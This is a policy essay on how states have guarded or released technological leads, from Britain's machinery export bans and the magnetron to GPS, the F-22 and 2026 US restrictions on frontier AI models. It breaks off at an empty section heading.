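The NSA gave up little when it published Ghidra, but states have also sold, shared or opened technologies that gave them a large lead. Britain tried for over a century to keep its skilled workers and machinery at home before it let them go abroad. In 1940 it gave its best radar component to the United States, and in 1946 it allowed the sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union. The United States opened its satellite navigation system, GPS, to everyone, but it has refused to sell its F-22 fighter even to close allies.

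### Britain's ban on exporting workers and machines

Private firms owned the machines that let eighteenth-century Britain make cloth more cheaply than its competitors, but Parliament treated the machines as a national advantage. At first the knowledge lay mostly with skilled workers, and in 1719 Parliament banned them from taking their trades abroad and made it an offence to recruit them. From 1774 further Acts banned exports of textile machinery, and by 1786 the bans covered equipment for making iron, steel, paper, glass, pottery and leather. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, the bans also covered parts, models and plans, and anyone who sued an offender could keep half of what the offender forfeited.

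*Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the two countries' rivalry, describes how France obtained both workers and machines anyway. John Holker, a French government agent from near Manchester, spent several decades collecting samples and tools and persuading experienced English workmen to move to France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

In *Damming the Flood*, the historian David Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans. He concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's article, adds that exporters could buy insurance against discovery. Britain also had few officials abroad who could identify offenders, apart from an energetic consul in Philadelphia.

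William Gladstone, the future prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1843 that smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Customs officers could seize only some of the parts, which were worthless by themselves, so the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them after all. In an 1841 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the Manchester MP Mark Philips said one exporter had shipped 500 banned cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, a farm tool. Philips also quoted the machine makers' estimate that smuggling out the machinery for a whole cotton mill cost an extra 25 per cent on average, which would have made the ban more like a heavy export tax than a barrier.

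Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824. The next year a committee recommended that officials license exports of machinery wherever they saw no harm to British trade. By 1841 the rules were as follows:

| What a foreign buyer wanted | Rule |
|---|---|
| Skilled workers | Free to leave |
| Steam engines, mill-work and most tools | Free to export |
| Machines that prepare cotton, wool, flax or silk for spinning | Licence needed |
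| Machines for the later stages of spinning | Banned |

A foreign mill that bought the licensed machines also needed the banned ones, which it had to get from a smuggler or a foreign maker. Britain also sold foreigners the tools to build their own machines. Philips reported that each year's tool exports nearly matched what eight or ten of the country's largest machine works would regularly use. The law had not adapted as industrial know-how moved from individual craftsmen into blueprints and machine tools.

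Machine makers wanted the export ban lifted. An inventor could patent a machine on the Continent but could not legally ship one there, so he had to set up a foreign factory or sell his rights to a foreigner. Many mill owners wanted to keep the ban because their foreign competitors paid lower wages. The mill owners blamed this wage gap partly on Britain's restrictions on imported food, which raised living costs.

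Gladstone, who by then ran the Board of Trade, replied to the mill owners that foreign mills would save little by buying British machines. He reckoned that, after carriage and import duty, they would save 5 to 10 per cent of what they spent on machinery. Opponents of export had themselves put machinery at no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it produced, so the saving came to between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent of that value. He added that British spinners freely exported yarn, which helped foreign weavers compete with British ones in the same way.

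Meanwhile, foreigners had built their own industry. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although speculation inflated the second figure. Parliament repealed the ban in August 1843 through a clause in a customs bill. According to Hansard, the bill's sponsor in the House of Lords called prohibition "literally impracticable and impossible".

The people who said the ban achieved nothing wanted it ended, and one of their own figures suggests it still had some effect. A deputation of machine makers told Gladstone that relaxing the ban would bring Lancashire orders worth at least £300,000, and that otherwise orders would be at most a tenth of that. They also claimed that makers in Zurich had stopped building cotton machinery once Britain eased its rules, because they could not compete with Lancashire. If so, selling a technology can protect a lead better than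 withholding it, because cheap imports discourage rivals from learning to make their own.

The repeal was a permitted release, but Parliament was reluctant. It kept the ban for about 70 years and lifted it only after smuggling and foreign competition had removed most of the benefit.

### The magnetron

Radar locates an aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and need a smaller aerial, which can fit inside a plane, but in 1939 nobody had a practical way of producing them with enough power. Early in 1940 John Randall and Henry Boot, two physicists at Birmingham University, solved this problem by building a cavity magnetron. Inventors in France, Russia and Japan had made cavity magnetrons earlier but had not developed them, according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019). Britain's lead therefore depended on its rivals continuing to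 neglect a device they had already invented.

The British government kept the magnetron secret from its enemies but badly needed factories to make it. In September 1940, with Britain facing invasion, Sir Henry Tizard led a mission of scientists who took the magnetron to the United States, which was still neutral. They hoped to exchange their blueprints and prototypes for help with the war, writes Evanson in *The Tizard Mission*. The British had at first hesitated to share the magnetron, according to Brittain (1985) in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*.

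The Americans received the knowledge to manufacture the device themselves. The mission led directly to the founding of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News. The laboratory's engineers built magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems. American wartime spending on radar, which Brittain puts at over $2 billion, was more than Britain could have afforded.

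This was a voluntary, selective transfer. Under the earlier decision rule, a monopoly on the magnetron was worth little to Britain if it could not produce enough magnetrons to win the war. The drawback was that the Americans kept their expertise in microwave technology after 1945, and Britain had no way to take the knowledge back. The gift also did not secure lasting cooperation in other fields, since Congress cut Britain off from nuclear information in 1946.

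### Jet engines for the Soviet Union

In the same year, Britain sold some of its best jet engines to the Soviet Union, which was fast becoming an enemy. Rolls-Royce, a private company, made the engines, the Nene and the Derwent, but the government decided whether it could sell them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, was under pressure because his government had heavy war debts, and it had offered to sell any Royal Air Force plane to any country with the cash. The Air Ministry did not object to the engine sale, because Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and was confident of staying well ahead of any customer.

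In spring 1946 the Soviet Union unexpectedly ordered 20 engines and warned that a refusal could damage relations and end Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, predicted that the Soviets might be copying them in as little as three to five years. "How mad we are!" he burst out at one meeting. Attlee approved the sale anyway, and by summer 1947 more than 50 engines had reached Soviet ports.

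Copying the engine took less time than even Bevin had expected. Eighteen months after the first shipment arrived, Soviet engineers had installed copies of the Nene in the first MiG-15 fighters. By 1950, when the Korean War began, the Soviet Union had hundreds of MiG-15s and was building more than 200 a month. In level flight the MiG was about 100 miles an hour faster than the American F-80C, and the newer F-86 was the only American fighter that could match it. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the improved Soviet version of the Nene was superior to any American jet engine.

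Rolls-Royce may well have stayed ahead of its Soviet customers, but American pilots still faced its older engine in combat. Britain had weighed its own military risk against its own need for money, and much of the harm fell on an ally. Stuart Symington, the US Air Force secretary, complained that the British had put economic factors ahead of military ones. The United States had also benefited from British engine exports. Time reports that the American company Pratt & Whitney held a licence to build the Nene, and that several American fighters and bombers used it.

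Smithsonian magazine argues that the MiG-15 would have had no realistic chance of controlling the skies over Korea without the British Nene engine. But the Soviets might not have needed British help for much longer. On May Day 1954 they flew large bombers over Moscow with a more advanced type of engine, apparently of their own design and more powerful than its British equivalent. The sale of the Nene probably saved them a few years, including those of the Korean War.

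By then Britain was trying to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, in a version with Rolls-Royce's newer Avon engine. Soviet bombers lacked engines of this type and so could not reach targets deep inside the United States, according to Engel (2000), in *We are not concerned who the buyer is*. American officials feared that communist agents would steal an Avon from a careless airline. The British cabinet responded with conditions that would let foreign airlines use the engine while making it hard for anyone else to study it:

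- No Comet could fly to or over communist territory.
- For an engine's first 18 months, British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British territory.
- Any spare engine in a foreign country had to stay in a building that the British owned and supervised.

The US government thought these safeguards were too weak, though an American negotiator admitted that his side was also under pressure from its own aircraft industry, which had not yet flown a jet airliner. Britain decided in 1954 to go ahead with the exports. Then, after an earlier loss near Calcutta, two Comets broke up in flight within four months. The government grounded the fleet, so the safeguards never had a proper test.

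### GPS: opening a service

GPS belongs to the US Department of Defense, which built it for the armed forces. Its satellites broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from that satellite. A timing error of a millionth of a second would put that distance off by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore needs signals from four satellites, three to fix its position and a fourth to correct its own clock. The satellites broadcast encrypted signals for military users and a civilian signal that anyone can receive.

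The Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access to GPS in 1981, two years before President Reagan made the promise that is often credited with opening the system to civilians. The promise came two weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people. The White House (1983) said it would make GPS available to civilian aircraft once the system was operational. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst who has traced the history of these decisions, finds no evidence that the promise changed the programme. A Pentagon memo of 1973 had already asked the designers to consider civilian needs. The promise mattered more afterwards, when officials who favoured civilian users repeatedly cited it in disputes with the military.

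Reagan's statement did not mention price, although people often remember it as a promise of free use. Congress ordered a study of user fees the following year. In its *1996 GPS Policy* (1996), the White House committed to providing the civilian signal "free of direct user fees".

The Pentagon worried that enemies would use the civilian signal to guide weapons, so it added a random error, called selective availability, that limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, many American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War carried civilian receivers, some sent by their families, so the Pentagon turned the error off.

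Civilians also found ways to remove the error. In differential GPS, a station at a precisely known position compares that position with the one GPS gives, then broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers. The Department of Transportation started a programme to send corrections by satellite to aircraft over the United States. Weeden notes that this programme worked against that of another federal agency.

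Businesses also had a growing stake in GPS accuracy. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND, warned that the United States would lose economic and diplomatic benefits if other countries came to see it as an unreliable steward of GPS. *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the system would support a $9 billion American industry by the end of the decade, and that users from Japan to Europe were considering alternatives.

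In March 1996 President Clinton announced that the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals would end within ten years, which gave the military time to find another way to deny GPS to an enemy. It ended at midnight Greenwich time on 1 May 2000. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), officials said that civilian receivers' error would fall from 100 metres to between 10 and 20. Assistant Defense Secretary Arthur Money said that the military had refused to stop the degradation until it could block the signal in a chosen area, and that the final test of this ability had succeeded around February. During a war in the Balkans, for example, it could deny GPS there without affecting users in Berlin or Athens. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) also said that, according to threat assessments, the change would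 have minimal impact on national security. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature, according to *Selective Availability*, an official web page.

The United States opened GPS to civilian users without giving away the means to provide the service. Published technical specifications let any company make a receiver, but a rival system would still have needed its own satellites, atomic clocks and ground stations. The Pentagon kept the satellites, the encrypted military signals and the ability to deny the civilian signal. American export controls still restrict sales of receivers with certain protections against jamming.

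Hosted access to an AI model is similar to GPS but gives the provider finer control. An AI company can close a single customer's account, whereas GPS signals travel only one way, so the Pentagon cannot tell who is using them and has to block everyone in an area. GPS is therefore good evidence that a government will open a valuable military system to the world when it can still keep an enemy from using it, but not that a government would publish something it could never take back.

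American officials also hoped that openness would give them more control. Weeden writes that they expected a free and accurate GPS to remove other countries' reasons for building their own systems, leaving the world dependent on one run by the US military. The European Union still started its Galileo programme in 1999, partly to gain independence, and American attempts to discourage the programme strengthened support for it. The Europeans then planned to put Galileo's protected signal on top of a new American military signal, because they believed the Pentagon could not jam one without jamming the other. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when the Europeans agreed to move their signal.

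Russia already had its own satellite navigation system, and China later built one. A free service may slow the spread of a technology, but a state that fears losing access still has a reason to build its own. The United States still gained a great deal from GPS. Weeden cites a 2019 study that estimated the benefits to the US economy at more than $1.4 trillion, though the study describes this estimate as very rough.

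### The fighter that Congress would not sell

The F-22 Raptor is a stealth fighter that the US Air Force has flown since the 2000s. In September 1997 David Obey, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, moved that the House of Representatives insist on banning the use of government money to approve or license the plane's sale to any foreign government (Congressional Record, 1997). Officials cannot process an export licence without spending money, so the ban was enough to stop any sale. The version described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* was 26 words long, and Congress renewed the ban year after year.

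Japan, Australia and Israel all expressed interest in buying the F-22. In the Congressional Research Service report *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan*, Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery (2007) set out for Congress the arguments for and against a sale to Japan. A sale would bring work to American industry, strengthen Japan's defences and make it easier for the two air forces to operate together. It could also spread the technology further and upset the regional balance of power. The Pentagon was officially neutral, although a later edition of the report says senior leaders had suggested they favoured foreign sales. The House tried to repeal the export ban in its defence spending bill for 2007, but opponents removed the repeal during negotiations with the Senate.

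The F-22's design was also an obstacle to exporting it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*, General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, said that the designers had never intended the jet for export, and that making its technology safe to release would be difficult and expensive, even for a partner as trusted as Japan. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2013) describes a bill that kept the export ban but let the Pentagon study an export model without the classified features.

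No foreign air force has flown the F-22, according to National Security Journal. Allies have bought the F-35 instead, a newer stealth fighter that its designers planned to export from the start.

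## How long an exclusive technology stays exclusive

How long a state keeps a technology to itself depends on what rivals can steal, invent or copy, as well as on what the state agrees to share. The United States refused to export the F-22, but China and Russia built their own stealth fighters. In past cases, exclusivity lasted from a few months to well over a decade. In AI, freely downloadable models matched the leading closed models about four to eight months after the closed models were released, according to 2026 estimates. A model that a government kept entirely secret might stay exclusive for longer.

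### Theft, independent invention and copying

Theft can end a long lead quickly, because the thief gets the results of research without doing it. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The Soviet Union still needed four years, largely because it had to build the reactors and plants that made its plutonium. Stolen software can be used much sooner. Hackers used an NSA tool for attacking Windows in the WannaCry attack within a month after the Shadow Brokers released it. The holder of a secret may also not notice a theft, and keep paying to protect what others already have.

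Guarding a secret doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. It went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

Rivals copy technology they can see or handle. In February 1943 German forces shot down a British bomber near Rotterdam and found a cavity magnetron in the wreck. Britain risked such a capture whenever it used the device over enemy territory. Even seeing a new technology from a distance helps a rival, because the rival learns that it works and is worth developing.

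The table shows how long some exclusivity periods lasted. The dates for nuclear weapons are those of the first tests.

| Capability | First holder | Rival | Exclusivity period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity magnetron | Britain, February 1940 | Germany, February 1943 | 3 years | Capture |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Espionage and Soviet research |
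| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Mainly Soviet research |
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years | Independent invention |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Independent invention |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, late 1980s | 13 to 15 years | Independent invention |

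How long the United States alone had the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as an equivalent. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion but used a less powerful design. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building and could not be used as a weapon.

Rivals who knew what they were looking for and had a state's resources caught up within about four years. Differential cryptanalysis stayed exclusive much longer, probably because few people outside IBM and the NSA had any reason to look for it. Secrecy could also outlast exclusivity, as when GCHQ hid its work on public-key encryption for two decades after outsiders discovered the technique.

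These cases probably understate how long exclusivity lasts. A secret can appear in a table like this only after someone else has matched the technology and its history has become public, so the longest-lasting secrets are missing.

### How long software flaws stay secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, largely avoided this problem. It used records of more than 200 exploits, programs that break into a computer through an undisclosed software flaw. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group of researchers, referred to as BUSBY. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown. The study included them by using survival analysis, a statistical method that counts a flaw still secret after five years as having lasted at least five years.

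The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Owners had little way to tell which would last. According to The Intercept (2017), severe flaws disappeared no faster than minor ones, and flaws in widely available programs no faster than those in obscure ones.

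Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile. This is lower than the 13 or 14 per cent a year that an average life of 6.9 years implies at a constant rate. Part of the explanation is that a software upgrade can make an exploit useless even if nobody has found the flaw. The time interval examined also matters. Ablon warned in slides for the Black Hat security conference that it can change the rediscovery rate significantly.

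Herr and colleagues found a higher rate among flaws that people had reported to software makers. Their sample contained 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

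The people in this study often searched the same popular products with similar tools, and many software makers pay for reports. Duplicates are therefore more likely than in a private stockpile. But people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has published a fix, so Herr and colleagues probably missed some rediscoveries. For example, their records did not count Heartbleed as a duplicate, because OpenSSL had credited only one of its discoverers.

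Neither study shows how often rivals find the flaws that governments keep. The best direct evidence covers only five serious flaws, exploited by NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked. Someone else had already found one of the five, a rate of 20 per cent. Herr and colleagues advise scepticism about this figure because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

### From a yearly rate to a survival curve

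If the yearly rate of rediscovery is constant, the probability that a secret is still exclusive after a number of years is

S = (1 − r)^t

where r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent, the probability of surviving three years is 0.943 × 0.943 × 0.943, or about 84 per cent. At a rate of 50 per cent, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

| Yearly rate | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
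|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 89% | 84% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| 50% (illustration) | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

An agency with 100 secret flaws could therefore expect to have about 84 left after three years at the lowest rate, but only 12 or 13 at the highest.

Both studies come from a time when people did most of the searching, and AI may raise the rate. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

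The curve also gives a value for L, the exclusivity period in the earlier rule for withholding a technology. A secret lasts about 17 years on average if the chance of losing exclusivity is 5.7 per cent a year, and about 17 months if the chance is 50 per cent. In the rule's first example, secrecy and publication were equally good when L was 12.5 months, so a state in that position would still choose secrecy at 50 per cent a year.

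A constant rate suits flaws that many scattered people might stumble on better than it suits a leading AI model, which a handful of well-funded rivals are trying to match. These rivals are unlikely to succeed in the first few weeks, but their chances rise steeply once they finish training their next models. Measuring how far behind the rivals are is therefore more useful for AI.

### How far open models trail closed ones

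The best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between the two groups is a rough guide to how long an American lead lasts.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better.

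That standard is generous to the followers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, eight months older, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5. The margins of error overlap, so Kimi's deficit against Gemini may be due to chance, and Epoch AI's method counts an open model as having caught up in such cases. If an open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months.

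The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag for one Chinese model. In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields, including cyber skills, programming and mathematics. It concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5 and was roughly eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months.

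The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's scored 78. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models will do on new tasks. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results.

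CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It rated the model's overall ability equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber skills equal to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. On longer tests, which simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the open-weight models had narrowed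 it.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

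Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure does not necessarily mean that the gap in cyber skills has widened. But AISI had warned that its own figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

All these tests may also miss some of what a model can do in practice. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that CAISI and Epoch AI give models only simple tools and a fixed budget, whereas developers train models to work inside more elaborate coding programs. A lag of four to eight months therefore reasonably summarizes the first half of 2026, but the exact lag depends on the tests and the model.

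### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can query a hosted model can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful because the new model can learn the method as well as the result.

Distillation replaces only part of the work of developing a model. Developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine its performance on particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the broadcaster VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training, and would therefore affect the updates that Chinese developers release between their flagship models.

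American laboratories say this copying is happening. In September 2026 Anthropic announced it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model, and credited changes to the model's architecture.

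These statements do not quite contradict each other, because a company could collect a rival's answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineering. The accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute and hold the customer records that would help settle it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the short lag is due to distillation. If distillation explains a large part of it, a government could lengthen its lead considerably by limiting hosted access, even if its rivals' talent and computing power stayed the same.

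### The rule on remote computing

A government can also lengthen its lead by denying rivals computing power. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

According to The Vanguard USA, a news site, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres that serve companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau and certain other countries. The rule applies if a data centre, or a linked group of them, will provide these companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that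 online shops use, are exempt.

By a rough calculation, a Chinese company could still train an early 2026 model such as Kimi K2.5 within the limit, but it would need other chips for anything much larger. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that, so 750 chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which would take these chips about seven months. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which would take them about seven years.

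VOA cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had been due that month but was behind schedule. One unnamed source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old, so it can hardly have caused the whole delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

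Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If a developer releases a model every 12 months instead of every six, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six, which adds three months to the lag. Another open-weight developer could release a model in the meantime, though, and the rule affects some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, to train models on its chips.

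Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the shift to Chinese chips could eventually make the industry harder to disrupt. In that case, the United States would have gained a longer lead now but would have less influence over China later.

### Why a secret model could stay exclusive for longer

All the estimates for AI start from the date a company released its model. The company had the model before then, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matched it four months after the release, the company had exclusive use of that capability for seven months.

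Release also helps rivals catch up, because they can see what the model does, measure their own progress against it and train on its answers. A government that kept a model for its own agencies would deny rivals these advantages. They might not even know the model existed, much as few people outside IBM and the NSA knew to look for differential cryptanalysis.

But secrecy would not stop other laboratories from pursuing the same methods with more computing power. Academics reinvented public-key encryption within a few years, although GCHQ had told them nothing. A rival state may also have an unpublished model that is better than anything its companies have released, which would make the true lead shorter than it appears from published models. A government that used the four-month lag to estimate L for a secret model could therefore get a figure that is too high or too low.

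## What the United States has done about AI models

American companies make most of the leading closed models, so the US government has the largest lead to protect. In 2026 it required one company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of these models, and asked another company to delay a launch. It is not known to have stopped anyone from publishing a model's weights.

### An unused rule on closed weights

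In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA compared three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and promoting openness. It recommended monitoring because restrictions would do little if other countries let their developers publish equally capable models, and because monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and develop tests. The agency left open the option of restricting publication later if evidence of danger grew.

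The Commerce Department went further in January 2025 with its rule on closed weights. The rule applied only to certain advanced models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). The National Law Review reports that companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and could expect a refusal outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad in data centres built around American chips. Developers of closed models already kept their weights private, so the rule would mainly have limited where they could store and run copies overseas.

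Companies had 120 days to prepare. As that period ran out in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement did not change the regulations, so officials could have revived the control without notice. The department removed the control on 19 November 2026, through the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule as saying that the old one "has never been enforced". The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights.

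The White House supported open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release, but promised a supportive environment for open models because American ones might become standards abroad.

### Who restricted what in 2026

Companies and officials often restricted the same model in 2026, sometimes on the same day. The table separates their decisions.

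| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes only to selected partners | Anthropic | Hosted access |
| 2 June | Executive order on early government access | President Trump | Timing, if the developer agrees |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to the models |
| 12 June | Worldwide shutdown of both models | Anthropic, to comply | Hosted access for everyone |
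| 26 June | Exemption for more than 100 American institutions | Commerce Department | Eased the limits on Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Timing of hosted access |
| 30 June | End of the licence requirement | Commerce Department | Nothing further |
| 8 July | Approval of a broad GPT-5.6 launch | Trump administration | Nothing further |
| Early August | Voluntary testing framework | Trump administration | Timing, reportedly for closed models only |
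| 19 November | Removal of the 2025 control on closed weights | Commerce Department | Nothing; it ended an unused limit on weights |

### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It judged the model too dangerous for public release and gave access only to selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI followed with a similar limited release of GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

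Companies chose to limit access to their AI models on security grounds long before the government became involved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation.

Some accounts confuse the Mythos releases. A law-firm note on Mondaq (2026), for example, calls the April model Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 launched in June alongside Fable 5.

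The April announcement alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order Trump signed was much milder than Hassett's idea. Under its official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of cyber skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can let officials help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary,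 and officials may not use this part of the order to require a licence for developing, publishing or distributing models.

CSIS reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review and that the White House postponed the signing after technology executives objected. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) says they had argued that the longer period would slow product releases. If open-weight models are four months behind a company's model and keep improving during the review, a 90-day wait uses up about three-quarters of the company's lead, and a 30-day wait about a quarter.

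CSIS considers the order largely an extension of existing practice, because the main American developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps: developers can decline to take part, officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

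### The letter of 12 June

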